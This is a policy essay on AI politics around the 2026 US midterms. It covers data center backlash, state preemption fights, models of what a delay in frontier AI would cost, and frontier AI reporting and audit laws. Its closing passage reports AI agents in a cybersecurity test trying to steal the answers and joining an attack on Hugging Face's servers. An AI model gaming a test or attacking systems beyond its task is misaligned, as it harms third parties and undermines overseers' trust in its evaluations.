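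CBS also found that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but this doesn't show that the issue moved votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers. In an August survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, whose researchers wrote the Talking Points Memo article, 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. At those rates, a group of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans would include 38 Democratic opponents and 26 Republican ones. If everyone voted for their usual party, 59 percent of the opponents would vote Democratic without the issue changing any votes.

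Republican voters' behavior is more informative. Most told CBS they didn't want a data center nearby, yet they overwhelmingly voted Republican. That opposition wasn't enough to make them abandon their party, and preventing an AI catastrophe, which is further from daily life, would presumably be a weaker reason to do so.

The UMass researchers say only that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses. The evidence supports that wording, but not the article's headline, which presents the contribution as fact.

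### Did AI boosters lose because they were boosters?

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI boosters were the most likely to lose. The magazine had used votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1, an AI skeptic, to 5, an AI booster. The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters.

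That conclusion also requires knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who won, which the article doesn't give. If 87 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect 13 of 15 even if AI had no effect on how people voted. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on this share, assuming for simplicity that 200 House Republicans sought reelection.

| Share of the 200 who were boosters | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost | Chance of 13 or more boosters among 15 losers if AI made no difference |
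|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 of 100 (13%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 0.4% |
| 70% | 13 of 140 (9%) | 2 of 60 (3%) | 13% |
| 87% | 13 of 174 (7%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 69% |

The result would be striking if half of House Republicans were boosters, but it could easily be luck if 70 percent were. Newsweek reports that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers, which it labels "Lean Booster," so boosters were probably common. But that average covers only one of five topics and includes senators, so it doesn't show what share of House Republicans were boosters.

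Even the missing number wouldn't be enough, because Republicans in safe seats rarely lose, whatever they think of AI. The useful comparison is between boosters and skeptics in equally competitive districts. The losers include Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey, who held the kind of suburban swing seat a party tends to lose when its president is unpopular. Only two of the 15 losers were skeptics, which may be too few for a comparison.

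The magazine's Senate figure is wrong as printed. It says that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent," had booster scores. Two of five is 40 percent, and one of the two boosters it names, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open seat.

In the same scorecard, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress held similar views on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centers, where Democrats averaged 1.97. Voters can use an election to change a policy only if the candidates differ on it. In most districts in 2026, a voter who wanted fewer data centers had a fairly clear choice, while one who wanted safety audits would have had to study the individual candidates. Politicians could therefore learn a lot from the midterms about voters' views on data centers, but almost nothing about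 their views on catastrophic risk.

### The sponsor who lost

Gabe Evans of Colorado did what the advocates of visible benefits recommend. Evans found an AI problem that constituents could see, wrote a bipartisan bill about it and got it through the House with 417 votes, but then lost the election. Husted, who led the effort in the Senate, also lost, as did Jen Kiggans of Virginia and Ryan Mackenzie of Pennsylvania, two Republicans in close races who had co-sponsored the bill.

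These defeats don't show that the bill was useless to them. Evans held what Saunders calls the most competitive House seat in Colorado, in a year when Republicans were losing similar seats across the country, and might have lost by more without the bill. The defeats also aren't a fair test of whether voters reward results, because the bill never became law and so produced none.

Husted's case is easier to interpret, because the opposing campaign made its argument in public. Husted had supported data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor. His Democratic challenger, Sherrod Brown, ran an ad saying that a huge data center was in Wood County because Husted "gave away $2.5 billion" to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. In his defense, Husted could point to a bill that had failed in the Senate five weeks before the election. A retrospective voter would reasonably give more weight to his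 years of support for data centers. Brown had spent heavily on the issue since at least the summer, when Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) found candidates in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from data centers.

Opposing data centers didn't reliably help Democrats either. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests that the issue no longer set the candidates apart because Republicans had turned against data centers too. Democrats in Republican-leaning districts may also have chosen the issue because it appeals to Republicans, then done worse because of where they were running. A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with the district's past voting, though candidates who chose to run these ads might still differ in other ways from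 those who didn't.

*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after calling on him to halt new data centers until the legislature could meet and restrict them. James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which the watchdog group Good Jobs First expects to cost about $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that people in rural counties had connected the tax breaks with the closing of their schools. That complaint is as much about fairness as about AI, and a candidate could have made it about tax breaks for other projects, such as a stadium.

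### What the money bought

Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI political funds struggled to turn their spending into victories. Senator Darlene Graham of South Carolina received $4.5 million in AI money, among the most of any candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, whose ads called her "Data Center Darline."

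The ads also accused Graham of caring more about the president's data center than about constituents' living costs. Because they combined AI with Trump and prices, nobody can say which part worked. Donors also tend to give to candidates in trouble, which makes the money look less effective than it is.

The industry's best-known success of the year was the defeat of Alex Bores in a primary that was partly about AI safety, a subject on which voters had little experience to weigh against the industry's ads. In the fall campaign, the industry was defending data centers that people could see and bills they had to pay. One primary and one Senate race can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with advertising working best on subjects voters know least about. If so, safety legislation is more vulnerable to industry spending than data center restrictions are.

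The National Republican Senatorial Committee seems to have decided that it could not solve the problem. In a letter discussed in PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, it called data centers a "sleeper issue" and said that campaigns "cannot fix the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy." The committee was excusing its candidates, but it was also signaling to AI companies that the party may not defend them if doing so causes it too much political harm.

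### Ninety-nine to one

Politicians have been more successful at stopping AI legislation than at passing it, and the best example is the fight over preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the vote to keep it.

The vote count understates support for the ban, because Ted Cruz of Texas, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and defeat was certain. By November 2025, Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt also failed, and President Trump then tried an executive order in December. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has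 fought each federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Much of the opposition to the ban in 2025 came from people with visible interests to protect. Country musicians in Nashville wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices, and parents' groups wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots for children. Their opposition also happened to protect policy on catastrophic risk, since California enacted a frontier safety law less than three months after the Senate vote and the ban would have impeded it. This is the strongest evidence that everyday concerns can serve safety, and it supports Anton Leicht's point that such coalitions are good at blocking things.

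They may be less help next time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, released a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft applies to state laws on AI development.

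This ban is much narrower than the one proposed in 2025, presumably because the drafters learned from that defeat. But state laws about AI development mostly target frontier models. A ban limited to those laws would leave musicians and parents with little to lose, so safety advocates would have to fight it without their most popular allies. The ban could still be worthwhile if Congress replaced the state laws with something stronger. Voters who mainly care about AI's effects on music and about chatbots probably wouldn't notice either way.

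### One sentence in a British manifesto

In one sentence of its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised both binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour won a large majority, so it could pass either measure without the opposition's help.

Parliament dealt with deepfakes first, making it a crime in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to create a sexually explicit image of an adult without that person's consent. By the end of 2025, the government still hadn't introduced a bill on the most powerful AI models, although more than 100 MPs and peers had backed a campaign for binding rules.

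The promise to ban deepfakes, which have identifiable victims, became law, while the promise to regulate frontier AI to prevent a disaster waited. Voters may not be the main reason. A deepfake ban is easier to write, and ministers worried that a frontier AI law could drive away investment or annoy the US government, which a deepfake ban doesn't risk. Charlotte Owen, who led much of the campaign for the deepfake offense, sits in the House of Lords, whose members never face an election. Legislators evidently respond to victims who can describe what happened to them, even when they don't need the victims' votes.

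## When local benefits and catastrophe prevention conflict

Britain's government could have kept both of its promises, because a ban on deepfakes doesn't hinder rules for the most powerful models. Many AI policies are just as compatible. Some protect people from both everyday harms and catastrophe. Others compete only because a legislature can't deal with everything in one session. A few, above all slowing down frontier AI, would deprive constituents of real benefits in order to lower the risk of catastrophe, and a legislator can't judge those without estimating both the benefits lost and the reduction in risk.

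### Defenses that pay for themselves

Testing sewage for viruses serves both local benefit and catastrophe prevention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district spends $2 million a year on testing. Doctors learn of a flu wave a week sooner, and hospitals call in extra staff. If this saves one life every five years, it is worth about $2.8 million a year at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life. The flu benefit alone exceeds the program's cost, so an official can support it without deciding how likely engineered pandemics are.

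Similarly, a hospital that fixes its software to keep out ransomware gangs is also harder for an AI agent to break into. A water plant whose staff have practiced running it by hand can keep operating whether a storm, a criminal or an AI system has knocked out the controls. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

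Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call such resilience the most neglected part of a broad set of defenses and want it to become central to AI policy. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, governments can't rely only on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) or on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Somebody will eventually misuse one, and the damage will depend on how well the target withstands it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for building up society's ability to adapt, alongside the many approaches that try to change how companies develop and release dangerous capabilities.

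The argument is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, which would give defenders time to learn. If AI gets past those limits quickly, well-maintained hospital software won't help much. But Kapoor and colleagues present resilience as one defense among several, so their case for it isn't an argument against audits.

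Even a policy that serves both aims may not serve them equally. The cheapest sewage tests look for viruses that scientists already know, which is enough to track seasonal flu. Detecting an unfamiliar engineered virus would require sequencing whatever genetic material is in the sewage, which costs more and adds little protection against flu. An official who buys only what the local benefits justify will choose the cheaper test.

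### Two bills, one calendar

The AI LEAD Act, one of several bipartisan bills that Gioino lists, would create a federal right to sue over harmful AI products. It doesn't conflict with the FRONTIER Act's audits, but a committee may have time for only one of the two bills this session.

Postponing a bill forgoes whatever it would have achieved in the meantime. In the invented House district, a year of audits saved 0.76 lives in expectation on the favorable assumption and less than 0.01 on the unfavorable one. If the right to sue would prevent one death in the district every two years, delaying that bill by a year would lose half a life in expectation. The audit bill should therefore go first on the favorable assumption and second on the unfavorable one. Members could also combine the two bills, but that would unite the opponents of both.

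Some researchers on bias and discrimination say that warnings of extinction have already received too much attention, distracting regulators, academics and funders from harms that AI is causing now. Bristow and colleagues, who summarize this complaint, add that some people on the other side deny there is any imbalance.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract individual people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential threats, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants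 then rated outcomes of AI, including present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
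| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they happen (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the complaint. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it didn't recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every harm instead of one, so it may well have been chance. The rises in concern about present harms are also uncertain, except for the one in the first study. The safest reading is that the headlines made people worry more about catastrophe and left their other worries roughly unchanged.

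But a participant in an experiment can rate both dangers a nine, while a committee with 20 hearing days can give one subject more time only by taking it from another. If every voter became more worried about both dangers, the committee would still have 20 days, and its chair would divide them according to party strategy, lobbying and what the president might sign. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

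*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows how much a critic would have to establish to argue that talk of extinction fed the AI investment boom and so drew attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. It concedes that talk of extinction can distract when it is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't exist and openly plays down current harms.

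Legislatures' actions so far hardly fit the complaint. Britain acted on deepfakes while its frontier AI bill waited, and in September 2026, amid warnings of extinction, the House passed a bill about electricity. Neither case proves that the everyday issue displaced work on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, for example, also faced a hostile president. Better evidence would come from counting the hearings, staff and grants devoted to each subject before and after prominent warnings.

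### The price of a year's delay

Slowing frontier AI means giving up some local benefits to help prevent a catastrophe, and some members of Congress want to make that trade. Janssen (2026) reports in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders were about to release a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control," Casar told a conference.

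To judge a delay by constituents' interests, a legislator needs four quantities. Let G be the income that an average constituent loses because AI's economic gains come later, and M the added chance of dying because medical advances come later. Let V be the value of a statistical life and k the share of constituents whom a catastrophe would kill. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by

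R = (G + M × V) ÷ (k × V).

The following numbers are only an illustration, for a delay of one year. For G, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe a "substantial change" scenario in which AI raises GDP by 8 percent by 2030. If that gain builds up evenly over four years, a year's delay makes output 2 percent lower in each of them. With output of $85,000 per person, G is 4 × 2% × $85,000 = $6,800. For M, suppose AI would have cut the death rate by 5 percent. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year, so M is 0.045 percent, or some 340 deaths in a House district. Let V be $14.2 million, and let the catastrophe kill everyone, so that k is 1. Then

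R = ($6,800 + 0.00045 × $14,200,000) ÷ $14,200,000 ≈ 0.09%.

The delay is worthwhile for these constituents if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 1,100. That is roughly a tenth of the AI risk that Toby Ord's estimate implies for a decade. If the skeptical forecasters who put the risk at 0.12 percent by 2100 are right, the delay would have to remove about three-quarters of that risk to be worthwhile.

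The weakest number is G. Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks what the economy would lose if companies stopped training frontier models but could still adapt existing ones and build new products around them, and reports finding no great analysis of the question. Much of the 8 percent might come from existing models anyway, in which case $6,800 is too high. It could also be far too low, since Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has GDP growing by 15 percent a year by 2030, although Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4 or 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

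Not all constituents would miss the growth, either. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so total pay falls unless GDP grows by at least a third. A year's delay might give an accountant who would lose their job in that scenario another year of salary.

### Investment, local taxes and retirement savings

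Voters would probably notice a fall in investment before they noticed any missing growth. But they wouldn't necessarily lose the full benefit of the investment boom, because resources now devoted to AI wouldn't otherwise sit idle, as Yglesias (2026) points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. Electricians could build something else, though perhaps not in the same town or at the same wage. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the research firm Capital Economics expects a retreat from AI investment to slow American growth but probably not to cause a recession, provided that demand for AI services holds up.

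Local governments could lose revenue more quickly. Loudoun County, for example, assesses new servers at half their cost and older ones at less. If a company that buys $100 million of servers there every year skipped a year's purchases, the tax on its servers would fall by a third that year.

The danger to retirement savings became clear in November 2026, when a market crash wiped out about $3 trillion. President Trump blamed the Democrats' election victory, but MacCarthy and Klaus reply that AI stocks had already been falling for weeks because investors doubted that revenue would match spending. In October, the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If MacCarthy and Klaus are right, some of the losses that opponents would blame on a slowdown law will happen even without one.

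A legislator shouldn't add share losses to G in full, because a share price is largely a claim on future profits that the GDP figure already includes. Share losses still matter politically, because a retiree can see them in an account statement but can't see their chance of dying fall by 1 in 1,100.

### Waiting when you are 20 and when you are 80

The medical harm from delay could be far greater than 340 deaths per district. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it goes well and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If success adds only 20 years to the original 40, the limit falls to 33 percent.

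Bostrom's more useful model is about when to launch. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk at launch starts at 20 percent. If safety work halves it every year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about two and a half years. If the risk falls by 10 percent of its value each year, the best delay is eight months, and if it falls by only 1 percent, waiting isn't worth it.

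These delays would be longer with realistic death rates. To get an average remaining life of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. But the paper's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. The difference matters for a short delay because the people who die during it lose the most. The table applies Bostrom's other assumptions to people with different death rates, starting from a 20 percent risk.

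| Person | Chance of dying this year | Cut in catastrophe risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | none needed |
| Average person alive today | 0.75% | about 0.5 percentage points |
| Person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | about 2 percentage points |
| 80-year-old American | about 5% | about 4 percentage points |

The 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting and puts off a one-in-five chance of death, while the 80-year-old may not live to see the cure. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the sick to prefer an early launch, at least if they think only of themselves. An official represents both young and old, and averaging their interests across the district hides the disagreement between them.

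Attitudes to risk matter as much as age. Jones (2025) finds that people with one standard set of preferences would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction in exchange for very fast economic growth. More cautious people, for whom extra consumption loses value faster, would accept 2 percent or less, but even they would accept about 25 percent if AI also halved death rates. The risk people would accept therefore depends largely on how much AI would improve health.

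The cures might not arrive promptly. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the objection that clinical trials, not drug discovery, hold medicine back. If so, delaying frontier AI by a year might delay treatments by much less. They think this should prompt a search for faster ways to test drugs, which would bring medical gains forward without speeding up frontier AI. Hospitals also need time to find out which tools work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a program for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

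Bostrom, like Shulman and Thornley, counts only people alive now. That premise can support both spending heavily on prevention and developing superintelligence quickly, depending on how much AI could lengthen lives. Giving weight to future generations would strengthen the case for delay, because they would lose everything in an extinction but little from a late start. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter defended leaving out future generations, arguing that nearly all political debate concerns living people, while another compared the exclusion to adopting a sociopath's outlook.

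### Whether the extra time buys safety

Published models of a slowdown show large benefits. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that divides its computing among customers, research on stronger AI models and research on safety. Suppose the lab's computing doubles every six months. If it waits a year, it has four times as much, so it can follow its original path of development with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In Gan's scenario, a policy of this kind cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent.

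Under the policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years, an entire House term. Few members would want to defend that under the visible-effects test. If safety research is more productive, the policy could devote seven and a half months to safety first, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

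A cut of 67 percentage points is more than 700 times the break-even figure of 0.09. But the 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats 75 percent as the top of a range and also tries 25 percent. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), racing leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and a two-year pause by all sides reduces that to 6.7 percent. The same pause leaves a risk of 26.1 percent if the final stage of AI development would take three years at full speed instead of 18 months.

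The case for delay can hold even if the starting risk is lower. Gan's policy removes about nine-tenths of the danger. If a year's delay did the same, it would still pass the illustrative test at an original risk of 1 percent, and would just pass at the skeptics' 0.12 percent. The most important assumption is that labs would use the extra time to improve safety.

A delay might not lower the risk, and could even raise it. Bostrom lists many ways for this to happen. Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programs. Chips and methods could keep improving during a pause, so that progress afterward comes in a dangerous rush. A pause that comes too early could also discredit a later one. If a delay has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.3 points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is 0.06 points, which fails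 the test.

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth." They should reach the most advanced AI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it widely, because researchers would then have the actual system to study. That makes sense if companies really would pause at that point. A legislator who doubts they would has a reason to slow them sooner.

### Do local data center limits slow frontier AI?

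Some opponents of data centers hope that keeping them out of town will also slow the race toward dangerous AI. This hope has some basis, because frontier developers need vast amounts of computing, and Bostrom expects measures such as taxes on data centers to slow AI progress a little, whatever their purpose. Davis and Olson (2026) report in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* that local governments passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. States can do more than local governments. Gioino reports that New York froze permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year, and that Texas halted new grid connections pending an audit. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, expects moratoriums and power shortages together to stall AI projects.

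So far the effect has been tiny. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the bans have delayed 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, equal to 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. If frontier training lost 6 percent of its computing power, and computing power kept doubling every six months, developers would make up the loss in about 16 days.

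Bans may matter more later. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, count at least 17 outright bans on large data centers among the November ballot measures and consider the buildout from 2028 onward uncertain. But companies can respond by building elsewhere, as Gioino notes. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) analyzes a system in which companies put new data centers where power is plentiful and send the work there. In that analysis, requiring responses in 50 milliseconds instead of 100 increased the share of capacity still facing delays by only about 3 percent. Model training is even easier to move because no customer is waiting for an answer. A project that leaves Ohio may move to Indiana, or to a country with weaker safety rules than either state.

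Developers can also make progress without more chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computing past improvements in AI methods had required, and concluded that caps on computing alone were unlikely to slow such improvements dramatically. The caps that might have done so were 10 to 100 times lower than the amount of computing companies used to train frontier models in 2025, and a town's zoning board cannot impose such caps.

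A shortage of computing could even make matters worse, because a lab that is short of chips may cut safety research or services to customers before it cuts work on its next model. Gan's policy also depends on abundant computing, because growth in computing lets a lab catch up on development while it uses most of its chips for safety work.

Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold AI companies accountable. A moratorium gives a council or legislature something to show angry voters, and may remove the pressure to write rules about the models themselves. When the moratorium expires, developers are under no more scrutiny than before.

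That outcome isn't inevitable, since supporters of moratoriums often want time to negotiate better terms. AI companies badly need grid connections, so a governor who controls them could ask for independent safety audits as well as quieter cooling fans. The FRONTIER Act might rule out the audit demand, because it would stop states from adding audit duties of their own.

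## How officials can answer for policies whose results cannot be seen

A governor who persuades AI companies to accept safety audits in exchange for grid connections will have no visible result to show voters if the audits work. Voters therefore need to judge the policy by something other than its results, such as the official's judgment, measurements that stand in for safety, the reasons experts give, or the conclusions ordinary citizens reach after studying the subject. These assessments hold officials accountable only if someone can lose a job because of them.

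### Trusting an official's judgment

Edmund Burke promised the voters of Bristol his independent judgment. He then supported freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants expected to take business from them, and lighter legal penalties for Catholics. By 1780 he had lost so much support that he withdrew from the election there. Voters had turned against him over policies whose effects they could see or thought they could foresee. If he had neglected some rare danger instead, they would probably never have known.

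In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin described representing people as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them." On this view, an official may go against constituents' wishes, but not habitually, and must explain why those wishes conflict with their interests. A senator who votes for AI audits that nobody in the state requested therefore owes voters an explanation at the time. Voters can check parts of that explanation, including whether the bill does what the senator said, where the risk estimate came from, and whether the senator mentioned lower estimates. But an honest explanation does not guarantee that the audits will work.

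Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) uses the term "anticipatory representation" to describe officials who try to do what voters will want at the next election, instead of keeping promises made at the last one. This gives officials a reason to change voters' minds before then, whether by informing or manipulating them. A House member who votes for audits in 2027 has until November 2028 to make the case for them, and news of AI agents breaking into companies would help. Without such news, voters will know little more about whether the vote was wise than they did when it was cast.

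Mansbridge also described "gyroscopic" representatives, whom voters choose because they expect them to do the right thing without supervision. She later argued that choosing representatives this way suits work that is hard to monitor. Voters worried about AI could ask who pays for a candidate's campaign, or whether the candidate has ever stuck to an unpopular position on technology. Party labels were little help in judging candidates on AI safety in 2026.

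Dennis Thompson's *Representing Future Generations* (2010) proposes trustees for people who can't vote yet. The trustees would protect future citizens' ability to govern themselves, rather than guess what those citizens will want. Thompson suggested that governments publish "posterity impact statements" to justify policies that might weaken this ability. An AI takeover would destroy it, but a safety law that nobody could ever repeal would damage it too. Voters can already partly test whether a law protects it by checking for an expiry date or a regular review. This test is little help in judging policies on an accident that kills 60 people and leaves democracy intact, or in deciding how much to spend on preventing one.

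Under all these theories, only present voters can remove a representative, and their evidence is what the representative has said and done. They can learn little from this about whether anyone is safer, so it helps if outsiders can measure something.

### What the frontier AI laws make public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million choose their own methods of managing catastrophic risk, but they must publish and follow them. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model.

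Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The maximum for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company large enough to be required to publish a safety plan.

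New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 after a substantial rewrite, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and issue annual reports.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires leading AI labs to hire outsiders every year to check whether they have followed their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The state's emergency management agency will administer the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the version the state Senate passed, the audits begin in 2028, and developers have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each one (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

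The FRONTIER Act would require similar audits nationally. The licensed verification organizations would also report at least every six months on whether the largest developers' precautions were good enough. Developers would publish redacted versions, and state attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports could challenge a redaction as too broad. The bill has been in committee since July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

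| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Regular outside checks | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | None required | Safety plans and model reports now; anonymized incident summaries from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None required | Safety plans, model reports and a state report each year |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Yearly audit | Safety plans, model reports and redacted audits; state incident summary by 2029 |
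| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 72 hours | Yearly audit, plus assessments every six months for the largest developers | Safety plans, model reports, redacted audits and redacted assessments |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. So far, much of the public evidence about compliance has come from the Midas Project, a private watchdog that compares developers' promises with their conduct. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). In September it accused the company again, saying that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, for its latest models (Forlini, 2026).

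Voters don't need to understand AI to check whether a company has published a document it promised. California's elected attorney general then has to decide whether to act. Voters who think the office has ignored a clear violation can elect someone else at the next election, without waiting for a disaster to show that the violation mattered.

A company's safety promises may be weak. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a low floor, requiring developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about following it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly describes what the law provides as "disclosure of intentions." An Illinois audit can verify that a company kept its promises, but a company could pass more easily by promising less. It would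 at least have to publish the weaker plan and a justification for the change, which critics could then attack.

Auditing also has the old problem that the company picks and pays its auditor. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still want to be hired again the next year. To counter this among verification organizations, the federal bill would require the government to revoke an organization's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The organization would keep its license if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. It would therefore have a reason to report every weakness it can find. The threat of lawsuits would be weaker, because victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for willful misconduct.

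Auditors also lack dependable tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, warns that outside audits and comparable safety reports rely on methods that "do not yet exist." Until they do, a clean audit will mostly show voters that a company followed its procedures.

### The hack that didn't count

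In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its agents a cybersecurity test. The agents tried to steal the answers, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. At a hearing on August 10, a state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

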